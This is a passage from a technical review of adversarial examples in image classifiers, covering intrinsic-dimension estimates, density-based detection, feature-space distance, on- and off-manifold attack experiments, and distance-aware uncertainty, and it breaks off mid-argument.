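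Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new images are almost never inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem that about 2^(d/2)/d points, spread evenly in a d-dimensional ball, are needed for their hull to contain a new one. By that formula, 50,000 points are enough for roughly 42 dimensions, while 3,072 dimensions would require about 10⁴⁵⁹.

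They measured the share of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet test images inside the hull, using image patches or shrunken images of up to 147 dimensions. The share fell towards zero as the dimension rose, and the same happened with a pretrained network's features. With 10 randomly chosen features, 92 percent of CIFAR test images were inside the hull of the training images, but with 20 features it was 21 percent and with 30 it was zero. Yousefzadeh tested the full images and found every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 13.7 from the hull, again after division by 255.

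The number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the data's intrinsic dimension. When Balestriero and colleagues drew points from a one-dimensional path that winds through many dimensions, the number needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of that space. Yousefzadeh found no low-dimensional manifold on which test images fall inside the hull, but the winding path shows that a low-dimensional manifold can exist without this property.

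The hull is also poorly suited to detecting adversarial examples because its shape doesn't match the manifold's. It contains the average of two training photographs, which is generally off the manifold, and excludes unaltered test photographs. The triangle inequality also applies to distance from the hull, so an attack at 8/255 can change an image's distance by at most 1.74.

### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

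Estimates of the intrinsic dimension support much of the argument about off-manifold directions. The participation ratio, one of two measures that Salvatore and colleagues use, starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

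Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/18 = 2, because the first direction has most of the variance. The ratio does not account for curvature, so points spread evenly around a circle have a ratio of 2 even though the circle is one-dimensional. It can also be far too low when a few directions have much more variance than the many others. Salvatore and colleagues obtain about 10 for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas Melamed and colleagues needed 216 directions to capture 95 percent of the variance of the whole dataset.

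The second measure, by Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, follows curved surfaces. For each image, it takes the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. A ball of radius r₂/m has a share m^(−d) of that ball's volume, so

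P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

Half of all ratios should therefore exceed the value m for which m^(−d) = 1/2, and solving for d gives

d = ln 2 / ln(median ratio).

A median ratio of 1.41 gives 2 dimensions, 1.072 gives 10, and 1.035 gives 20. Facco and colleagues fit a line to 90 percent of the ratios instead of using only the median, which makes the estimate more stable. With either method, a dimension of 20 means the second neighbour is typically only 3.5 percent farther than the first. A median of 1.030 instead of 1.035 would raise the estimate to 23.

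Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a maximum-likelihood estimator that applies the same reasoning to the k nearest neighbours, and compared it with three other methods on some datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and MS-COCO contains everyday scenes:

| Dataset | Maximum likelihood, k = 3 to k = 20 | Two nearest neighbours | Distances along a neighbour graph | GeoMLE |
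|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| SVHN | 9 to 19 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 11 | 7 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 to 23 | 9 | 8 | 93 |
| CelebA | 9 to 26 | | | |
| MS-COCO | 22 to 37 | | | |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | | | |

All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but they vary widely, from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10. Even the same method gives conflicting results. Salvatore and colleagues applied the two-neighbour method to single classes of CIFAR-10 and obtained 21 for cats and 23 for trucks, but Pope and colleagues report 11 for the whole dataset, which can't have fewer dimensions than any of its classes.

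### Small samples and the scale of the estimate

These methods underestimate high dimensions when they have too few images. Salvatore and colleagues treat their two-neighbour figures as lower bounds, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Pope and colleagues tested the bias on 10,000 dog images from a generator, varying its number of free inputs. With 16 free inputs, the estimates ran from about 10 to 19, depending on k. With 64, they ran from 20 to 32, and doubling the inputs to 128 left them almost unchanged. The number of inputs is only an upper limit on the true dimension, because the generator may not have used all of them.

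A second test leaves less room for doubt. Pope and colleagues added random noise with a known number of dimensions to the CIFAR-10 images, which guarantees that the true dimension is at least that high:

| Dimensions of added noise | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 21 |
| 256 | 20 | 28 |
| 1,024 | 57 | 78 |
| 2,560 | 136 | 197 |

Data with at least 256 dimensions produced an estimate of 20 to 28, so ordinary photographs with an estimate of about 20 could still have a true dimension in the hundreds.

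Noise can also raise the estimate, because the dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added very slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the method estimated a dimension of 2. With more, neighbouring points were so close together that the noise affected the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend repeating the calculation with different sample sizes and looking for a range where the result is stable. For handwritten 2s, they estimated a dimension of 13.4 with 300 to 500 images.

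Adversarial perturbations have a size of 1.74 or less. Nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10 are about 9.9 apart, more than five times as far, so nearest-neighbour estimates can't show how many directions photographs vary in at the scale of a perturbation.

This uncertainty about the manifold's dimension matters little to the argument that errors lie off the manifold, because even a dimension of 500 would leave more than 2,500 off-manifold directions in a CIFAR-10 image. It matters more to the argument that errors on the manifold are unavoidable. With an error rate of 1 percent, the upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error falls from about 0.5 on a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1 to about 0.13 in 300 dimensions.

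### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model, the type of generator behind many image-making programs, learns to remove noise from images. Because it learns from the whole training set, it can estimate the dimension of the data manifold around a single image without needing close neighbours.

Suppose we add noise with a small standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image on the manifold. An ideal denoiser can remove the noise that points off the manifold, because clean images don't vary in those directions, but not the noise along the manifold, because the result could equally be a slightly different clean image. If the manifold has d dimensions, the remaining squared error is about dσ², so dividing it by σ² gives an estimate of d.

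Yeats and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, show that the dimension is a lower bound on this kind of error. A real denoiser's mistakes add to the error and so raise the estimate. In 3,072 dimensions, the total squared noise is 3,072σ². The estimate for a 20-dimensional manifold is 20 only if the denoiser removes 99.3 percent of this noise. If it removes 90 percent, the estimate is 307.

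Two methods from 2024 use the same models in different ways. Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds*, add slight noise to an image many times and collect the model's corrections. These point back towards the manifold, so the number of independent directions among them estimates the number of off-manifold directions. For handwritten digits, their estimates of the manifold's dimension were several times higher than the nearest-neighbour estimates. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use the density of the noisy data. At a point on the manifold, this density is proportional to σ^(−(D − d)), so d can be calculated from how fast the density falls as σ grows. Their estimates vary with the noise level and the design of the network.

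These methods allow estimates at scales finer than the gaps between training images. However, those estimates describe the manifold the model has learned, and there is no independent measurement of photographs at that scale to check them against.

### Density as a substitute for distance

A generative model that supplies a probability density seems to avoid the need for neighbours. Density should be high where photographs are common and low off the manifold. PixelDefend, a defence against adversarial examples, relies on this idea.

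Density has a real advantage over pixel distance, because it takes into account how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose images follow a normal distribution and have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each of 3,000 directions. A perturbation of length 0.21 along those directions lowers the log density by

0.21² / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 220 nats,

where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms. The log density of unaltered samples from a 3,072-dimensional normal distribution varies with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. A perturbation that changed the nearest-neighbour distance by 0.02 percent would therefore stand out clearly.

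For real photographs, though, density proved misleading. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained several types of generative model on CIFAR-10. The models assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Models trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to SVHN's pixel values, which have similar averages to CIFAR-10's but vary less.

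The same thing happens in a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample is between 53 and 58 units away from it, because there is much more volume at that distance. This shell is the distribution's typical set. Halving every coordinate of a typical sample, which is equivalent to halving an image's contrast, raises the log density by about 1,152 nats, so the new point has a far higher density than any sample the distribution will realistically produce.

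One response is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. This catches the low-contrast image but misses any foreign image with ordinary density. Another 2024 paper by Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, combines density with intrinsic dimension. A low-dimensional region can have high density and still contain almost no probability, because its volume is tiny. An image with high density and an unusually low local dimension is therefore suspicious.

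Density models may also be wrong off the manifold, even if they score well on photographs. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that produces photographs from an excellent model 1 percent of the time and white noise the other 99 percent. Its log-likelihood on any photograph is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of the excellent model, which is a small gap given that models can differ by thousands of nats on CIFAR-10. The two models therefore assign similar log-likelihoods to photographs but very different ones to noise. Fitting the data leaves a model's density undetermined in much of the surrounding space, as it does a classifier's slopes.

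Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, raise a problem that remains even when the density is exactly right: its ranking depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the brightness b of an image ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2b. The same images have different densities if we record b² or b⁴ instead:

| Recorded quantity | Density at b = 0.2 | Density at b = 0.8 |
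|---|---|---|
| b | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| b² | 1 | 1 |
| b⁴ | 12.5 | 0.78 |

The darker image has the lower probability density in the first row and the higher density in the last, although every version contains the same information. A change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others, and the density changes so that each region keeps the same total probability. Image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and nothing about the photographs makes that scale the right one for detecting anomalies.

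The ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the stretching affects both equally. But choosing the second density amounts to deciding what sort of anomaly to look for. One can also object that pixel values are whole numbers, so each stored image has a true probability that no relabelling can change. That answers the point about coordinates but not the one about typical sets, because a single low-contrast image can still be more probable than any one of the far more numerous ordinary photographs.

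### Distance in a network's feature space

A trained network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, before assigning it a class. Many changes that greatly affect the pixel distance between two images have little effect on the distance between their features. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) uses feature distance to find near-duplicates in the CIFAR datasets, such as copies with a different contrast or a slight shift, which a search for identical pixels misses. The network is trained on altered copies of each image, which tends to make their features similar.

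Distances based on learned features also agree better with human judgement than L2 distance does. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) tests how often measures match people's judgement of which of two distorted images is closer to an original. L2 distance matched 62.9 percent of the time, and two learned measures, E-LPIPS and DISTS, about 69 percent. Shifts of up to three pixels reversed the L2 ranking in up to 29 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 12 percent for the learned measures.

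*OCCAM* (2024) found that the distance between an image and its nearest neighbour fell quickly towards zero as the number of samples grew, and suggests that pretrained networks map images to only a small part of the feature space.

All of these gains come from discarding information. The network whose features Yousefzadeh examined reduces each 3,072-value image to 64 numbers. At any image, tiny pixel changes in at least 3,008 independent directions therefore leave the features unchanged, to a first approximation. Some of these changes are harmless, but others may move the image off the manifold, and feature distance can't detect them.

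Feature collapse occurs when a network gives clearly different inputs nearly the same features. The term comes from a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. Ordinary training rewards a network only for separating the classes, so if the amount of blue is enough to tell ships from cats, the network can discard everything else. A house number painted on a blue wall then gets nearly the same features as a ship at sea, so its distance from the training data in feature space is close to zero. Some training methods counter this by making features preserve distances between inputs.

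Distances in feature space can be badly misleading, as the inputs that CLIP classified as photographs of bedrooms show. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption by the angle between their features, with a maximum of 1. According to Salvatore and colleagues, photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The inputs they made by adjusting random noise scored at least 0.6, so they were closer to the caption in feature space than photographs typically are.

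Adversarial examples exploit the network's sensitivity to some changes as well as its insensitivity to others. To change the predicted class, a small perturbation must move the features across a boundary, so the move in feature space can be large. Even then, the new features may resemble those of ordinary images from the wrong class. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) used barely visible changes to give one image internal features very close to those of a completely different image. Detectors based on feature distance have to handle such attacks.

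A feature space that preserved pixel distances exactly would rule out both collapse and large jumps, but it would have the same limits as pixel distance. An attack at 8/255 could change an image's distance from the training data by at most 1.74, and shifting the image by one pixel could change that distance by more.

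## Experiments on natural images with an estimated manifold

On letters and curves drawn by a program, ordinary attacks left the manifold, and attacks confined to it succeeded less often. Researchers have repeated these tests on photographs, using an estimate of the manifold because the true one is unknown. The results are harder to interpret, mainly because every kind of estimate has its own errors.

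### Three ways to estimate the manifold

Researchers who use a density model treat low density as a sign that an image is off the manifold. High density doesn't prove that an image is on it, as the high densities of house numbers showed. A busy photograph can also have a much lower density than a plain one without being any less natural.

Experiments that use a generator treat the set of images it can produce as the manifold, and the attacker changes the generator's latent variables. To attack a particular photograph, the attacker must first find latent variables that reproduce it, and the copy is often blurred. The generator may also produce unrealistic images. A small change to the latent variables can alter many pixels by a large amount, and it may change what the image shows.

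The simplest estimate uses the directions in which the training images vary most. It treats changes to an image along these directions as staying on the manifold and changes along the directions of least variation as leaving it. This method needs no generator, and the attacker can keep to an ordinary limit on pixel changes. However, a flat space must have many more dimensions than a curved surface, such as the images of a sliding letter R, to contain it, and most of that space is off the manifold.

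### The density of adversarial examples

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested whether adversarial examples have low density. They trained a model called PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It predicts each colour value from the values before it, and multiplying these predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image, p(x). Song and colleagues express this as

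bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072.

A higher figure means a less probable image. CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0.

To judge a single image, they rank it by probability among the N training images. If T of these are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1) / (N + 1). The p-values of ordinary images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a p-value near 0 means the image is less probable than almost all the training images.

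Song and colleagues attacked a network with 92 percent test accuracy, using four methods and a budget of 8/255. All four made the images less probable. Detection worked best for the fast gradient sign method and its repeated version, the basic iterative method, which make larger changes. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. The p-values of the images they produced overlapped more with those of clean images, but were still not uniformly distributed.

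Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the density. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of 10,000 unaltered test images. The network still classified 87.3 percent of the noisy images correctly. A low density can therefore show that an image was altered, but not that the classifier will get it wrong.

Noise stands out because nothing in the image predicts it. The noise changes each colour value by a random whole number from −8 to 8, and these 17 equally likely outcomes take log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, to describe. Even a perfect model would therefore need at least 4.09 bits per dimension on average for such images, apart from values clipped at the ends of the colour range. Adversarial perturbations that resemble noise would raise the number of bits needed for the same reason.

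Song and colleagues also describe a deliberately bad classifier. It copies their network's answer on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random on the rest. They calculate that it would get about 90.6 percent of test images right but only 11.0 percent of noisy ones. Two classifiers can therefore have nearly the same test accuracy but behave completely differently off the manifold, so whether leaving the manifold leads to errors depends on the classifier.

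### Moving images back towards the manifold

If attacked images fool a classifier because they are improbable, making them more probable should restore the right answer. PixelDefend does this before classification, a process called purification. It works through the image and replaces each colour value with the value within 16 steps of the original that is most probable under PixelCNN.

Song and colleagues compared PixelDefend with feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the image without using a model of the data. The table gives the accuracy of the same type of network on CIFAR-10:

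| Attack, budget 8/255 | No defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 15% | 20% | 46% |
| Basic iterative method | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Feature squeezing, a simple smoothing method, undid the two smallest attacks almost as well as PixelDefend did, so recovery from those attacks is weak evidence that density matters. PixelDefend's density model made a clear difference only against the two larger attacks.

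All these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the classifier and PixelDefend together, but failed because the gradients became too small to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later succeeded, reducing accuracy from 46 to 9 percent. For most images, therefore, some perturbation within the budget still causes an error after PixelDefend has moved the image towards higher density. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

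Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model for the same purpose, adding noise to the image and then removing it. Robust accuracy was again considerably lower in later evaluations with stronger attacks than in the original tests. Even if the defense had held up, it would be weak evidence about where adversarial examples lie, because added noise can hide a small perturbation whether it points along the manifold or away from it.

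### Attacks through a generator

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built a dataset of natural-looking images whose manifold is known exactly. They selected 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, and trained a StyleGAN generator on the training photographs. They then replaced every photograph with the closest image the generator could produce, so that every image in the new dataset lies exactly on the generator's manifold. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold attack could change each latent variable by up to 0.02.

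Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran similar tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, which also has an encoder that finds latent variables for a given image. They gave the generator the correct class along with the latent variables to keep the class fixed during the attack.

The table gives accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training with pixel attacks, generator attacks or both. Both attacks used projected gradient descent:

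| Images | Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Generator attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
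| CIFAR-10 | Generator attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | Generator attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

The ImageNet figures come from Lin and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues reprint them almost unchanged (they give 0.03 instead of 0.25 percent), so the two papers don't provide independent evidence on ImageNet.

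Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, but the table doesn't support this for ordinary networks. The pixel attack did more damage on MNIST and very slightly more on ImageNet, while the generator attack did more on CIFAR-10 by only two percentage points. Among networks trained against one of the attacks, each attack did more damage to those trained against the other, which shows only that each defence works best against the attack used in training.

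The two attacks' budgets also can't be compared. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generator attack can move an image a long way in pixel space, and they set its budget by how good the resulting images looked. Their CIFAR-10 generator had 128 latent variables. With an autoencoder of the same latent size, Shamir and colleagues found an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 photograph and its reconstruction, while a pixel attack at 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. The generator attack may therefore exceed the usual pixel budget before it changes any latent variables.

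Blurring could account for some of the errors on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues report that small latent changes blurred the images, but not how often their network misclassified unattacked reconstructions. Reconstruction alone could reduce accuracy substantially. A network that Lin and colleagues trained on generated images scored 74.72 percent on generated test images but only 67.21 percent on the corresponding photographs. After training against the generator attack, accuracy under attack was only 26.66 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.78 percent on MNIST. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images may no longer have shown their class clearly.

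Lin and colleagues avoided the reconstruction problem by starting their attack from images that the generator had already produced. The attack still reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.26 percent, whereas Kindermans and Staats found 94.8 percent accuracy under on-manifold attacks on curves. Lin and colleagues' network was much less accurate before the attack, which fits the link between on-manifold errors and test error. Their manifold is exact only in the sense that the generator can produce every altered image. Unlike with the curves, no program could recompute the true class after a change, so some apparent errors may be correct answers about images whose class had changed.

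The effect of training is better evidence about the off-manifold explanation than the success rates are. If pixel attacks mainly exploited on-manifold errors, removing those errors should make pixel attacks less successful. On MNIST, training with generator attacks removed nearly all the on-manifold errors that the attack could find, but accuracy under the pixel attack was still only 2.11 percent. On ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy to 27.53 percent under the generator attack but only 0.25 percent under the pixel attack. Stutz and colleagues had found the same pattern for letters. Training against pixel attacks raised accuracy under generator attacks by only about 5 to 7 percentage points, so the two kinds of attack seem to exploit largely separate weaknesses.

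Training on both attacks also helped against some attacks that Lin and colleagues had left out of training. Under an attack that adds artificial fog, accuracy was 31.78 percent after training on both, compared with 19.76 percent after training on pixel attacks alone. On the original photographs, which needn't lie on the generator's manifold, the figures were 36.25 and 23.28 percent.

### Attacks along the leading directions

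Xiao and colleagues also ran an on-manifold attack that kept to an ordinary pixel budget. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ranked the 3,072 perpendicular directions by how much the training images vary along them. They then allowed the attacker to use only the first or last so many directions, with an L2 budget of 0.5. An ordinary network had 92.14 percent accuracy without an attack:

| Directions available to the attacker | Accuracy |
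|---|---|
| First 500 | 12% |
| Last 500 | 22% |
| All 3,072 | 5.27% |

They take the lower accuracy in the first row as evidence that on-manifold examples are more powerful. However, the 500 leading directions far exceed the estimated intrinsic dimension of about 20. If 20 of the 500 directions at some image run along the manifold, a random perturbation within the 500 has 96 percent of its squared length off the manifold. An attack confined to the leading directions can therefore be almost entirely off-manifold. The experiment is closer to a comparison of fine detail with the broad patterns of light and colour that dominate the leading directions.

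The second row is easier to interpret because CIFAR-10 images hardly vary along the last 500 directions, so an attack along them has to leave the region that the images occupy. This attack cut accuracy by about 70 percentage points, which supports the claim that networks are highly vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations.

The results for an adversarially trained network are inconsistent, so they don't show which directions matter more for such networks. Xiao and colleagues claim that the leading directions again do more damage, and report accuracies of 58.74 and 66.43 percent under attacks limited to 1,000 directions. But they attribute the lower accuracy to the last 1,000 directions, which would mean that those do more damage. The labels may be in the wrong order, since they mention the first 1,000 before the last in the same sentence. Both accuracies are also lower than the 73.22 percent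 they report for an unrestricted attack on that network. An unrestricted attack can use every perturbation available to a restricted one, so if it were equally effective and had the same budget, it would leave accuracy no higher.

Their theory also favours the off-manifold explanation. It uses a model from Ilyas and colleagues, in which two classes have normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. Along each direction i, let μᵢ be the mean of one class and λᵢ the variance. The classifier then computes the score

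μ₁x₁/λ₁ + μ₂x₂/λ₂ + …

and decides by its sign. If the classes differ even slightly along a direction with little variance, that direction gets a large weight, and a small perturbation along it changes the score a great deal. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in every direction. A thin data distribution is the opposite case.

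In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as multiplying each variance λ by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is a number that falls as the perturbation budget grows. With L = 10, a variance of 1 grows by a factor of 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 by a factor of 13.7. The weights fall by the same factors, so adversarial training mostly reduces the classifier's sensitivity along thin directions. If the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, training against generator attacks multiplies every variance in the subspace by the same factor. This may be why neither kind of training gives much protection against the other attack. Xiao and colleagues themselves state that ordinary attacks and adversarial training concentrate on off-manifold directions.

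### Training on wrongly labelled adversarial examples

In the normal model, the large weights along thin directions are learned from differences between the classes, whereas in the earlier linear example they were left over from the random starting weights. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. They trained a new network on adversarial examples labelled with their wrong classes.

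One version chose the wrong class for each image at random. The other used a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats. With a fixed rule, everything a person can see in the images is consistently paired with the wrong class, so a network that learned the visible shapes would misclassify ordinary test images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and added perturbations that fool only one network. To make these, they searched for changes that misled the target network while four other networks, with the same design but different starting weights, kept the original class. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10:

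| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, random wrong class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, wrong class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |
| Fools one network only, random wrong class | | 11.3% | |
| Fools one network only, fixed rule | | 7.8% | |

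Slopes left over from random starting weights contain no information about the classes. If ordinary attacks exploited only these slopes, a new network trained on the relabelled images should do no better than chance on ordinary photographs. The accuracies in the second and third rows are well above chance, so leftover slopes can't be the whole explanation. A small part of the accuracy in the second row may come from visible features, because the perturbations can slightly strengthen those of the new class. This strengthening can't explain the accuracy in the third row, where the visible features indicate the wrong class.

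The experiment doesn't show that adversarial examples lie on the manifold, because a perturbation can contain patterns that the network learned from the data and still move the image off the manifold. For example, an attack might add a faint pattern typical of cat photographs to a photograph of a dog. The pattern and the dog may each occur in natural photographs, but the combination may never occur in one.

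Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 network. The more a design learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to shared non-robust features, but the dimpled manifold model also predicts that different networks will have similar decision boundaries, because the boundaries all lie close to the same manifold.

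The last two rows show that some adversarial examples contain almost no usable information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such examples exist, citing similar work by Preetum Nakkiran. To see how often ordinary attacks produce them, Crawford and colleagues measured how much each perturbation changed the average output of the four other networks. On their scale, 1 is the typical difference between two unaltered images from the two classes involved. The table gives the share of successful attacks on an ordinary network that scored below 0.1:

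| Budget | Share specific to one network |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Changing every colour value by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.22, close to the average of 0.21 for the smallest perturbation that fools an ordinary network. Many of the errors nearest to an image therefore seem to be specific to one network, as leftover slopes would be, while attacks at the usual budget mostly use patterns that several networks share. However, the attack takes 100 steps towards the chosen class and doesn't stop at the nearest error, so the small share at 8/255 describes only what this attack produces and doesn't show which errors exist within the budget.

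Adversarial examples specific to one network are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked at 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's chosen class 95.1 percent of the time, but 85.7 percent of those specific to one network returned to their original class. The same fragility may explain why feature squeezing undid the small DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations.

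Sharpness-aware minimization, a different training method, mainly reduces these network-specific errors. It looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 percent and cut the share of attacks specific to one network from 64.3 to 27.8 percent. But the average L2 length of the perturbation needed to change the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

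## Arguments for and against uncertainty that grows with distance

A classifier that makes errors close to ordinary photographs might still report high uncertainty on them. Whether its uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data is a separate question from where those errors lie. Researchers developed most of the arguments for and against such growth with out-of-distribution inputs in mind. Adversarial examples are a harder case because they lie close to ordinary images and still show the original class.

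### Defining distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a classifier distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy or predictive variance, depends on the input only through its distance from the training domain:

u(x) = v(d(x, training domain)),

where v is a monotonic function. The training domain is the part of the input space that supplies the training data. The distance should use a metric that reflects meaningful differences. For two sentences, this would be how similar their meanings are, not how many words one must change to turn one into the other.

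Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because a constant function is weakly monotonic and a model that is equally uncertain everywhere would therefore qualify. The definition also requires any two inputs at the same distance from the training data to have the same uncertainty. Predictive entropy can't meet this requirement if one digit is clear and another, equally far away, could be a 1 or a 7. The definition makes most sense for epistemic uncertainty and a strictly increasing function v.

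The choice of d matters more. Liu and colleagues use the average of ‖x − x′‖² over the training data x′. Suppose half the training data are at −3 on a line and half are at +3. The empty midpoint has a mean squared distance of (9 + 9)/2 = 9, while a training point at +3 has (0 + 36)/2 = 18. A model that satisfied the definition would be more certain at the midpoint than at the training points. In general, the mean squared distance equals the squared distance to the average of all the training data, plus a constant. An image classifier would therefore have to be most certain about the blurry average of its training images.

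*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, uses the average distance without squaring it. That average is 3 at the training points, at the midpoint and at every other point between them.

Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025), in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, replace the average with the distance to the nearest training point, which gives 3 for the midpoint and 0 for the training points. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) likewise calls for variance to be lowest nearest the training data, and tests for this with three separate clusters. Distance to the nearest training point is the sensible measure, and the rest of this section uses it.

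An error bound that grows with distance in each coordinate need not grow with distance from the training data overall. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, found this flaw in their own method, which adds up a separate error bound for each coordinate. With training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the interpolation part of the bound is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), because each of their coordinates occurs in the training data. Yet both points are 2 away from the nearest training point. The number of such false matches grows exponentially with the dimension.

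Distance awareness is measured here as the share of sampled points where uncertainty doesn't fall as one moves directly away from the nearest training point. Adding a term that grows with the true distance raised this share from about 85 percent to 98 or 99 percent, which matched a Gaussian process.

### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues argue that good uncertainty estimates require distance awareness. Their argument starts from strictly proper scoring rules, which only the true probabilities minimise. One such rule is the log loss, −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. They reject calibration error because a classifier can bring it to zero while ignoring the image. For example, with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class 10 percent on every image is perfectly calibrated.

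Next, they split the true label probabilities, p*, into a part inside the training domain and a part outside it:

p*(y | x) = p*(y | x, inside) × P(inside) + p*(y | x, outside) × P(outside).

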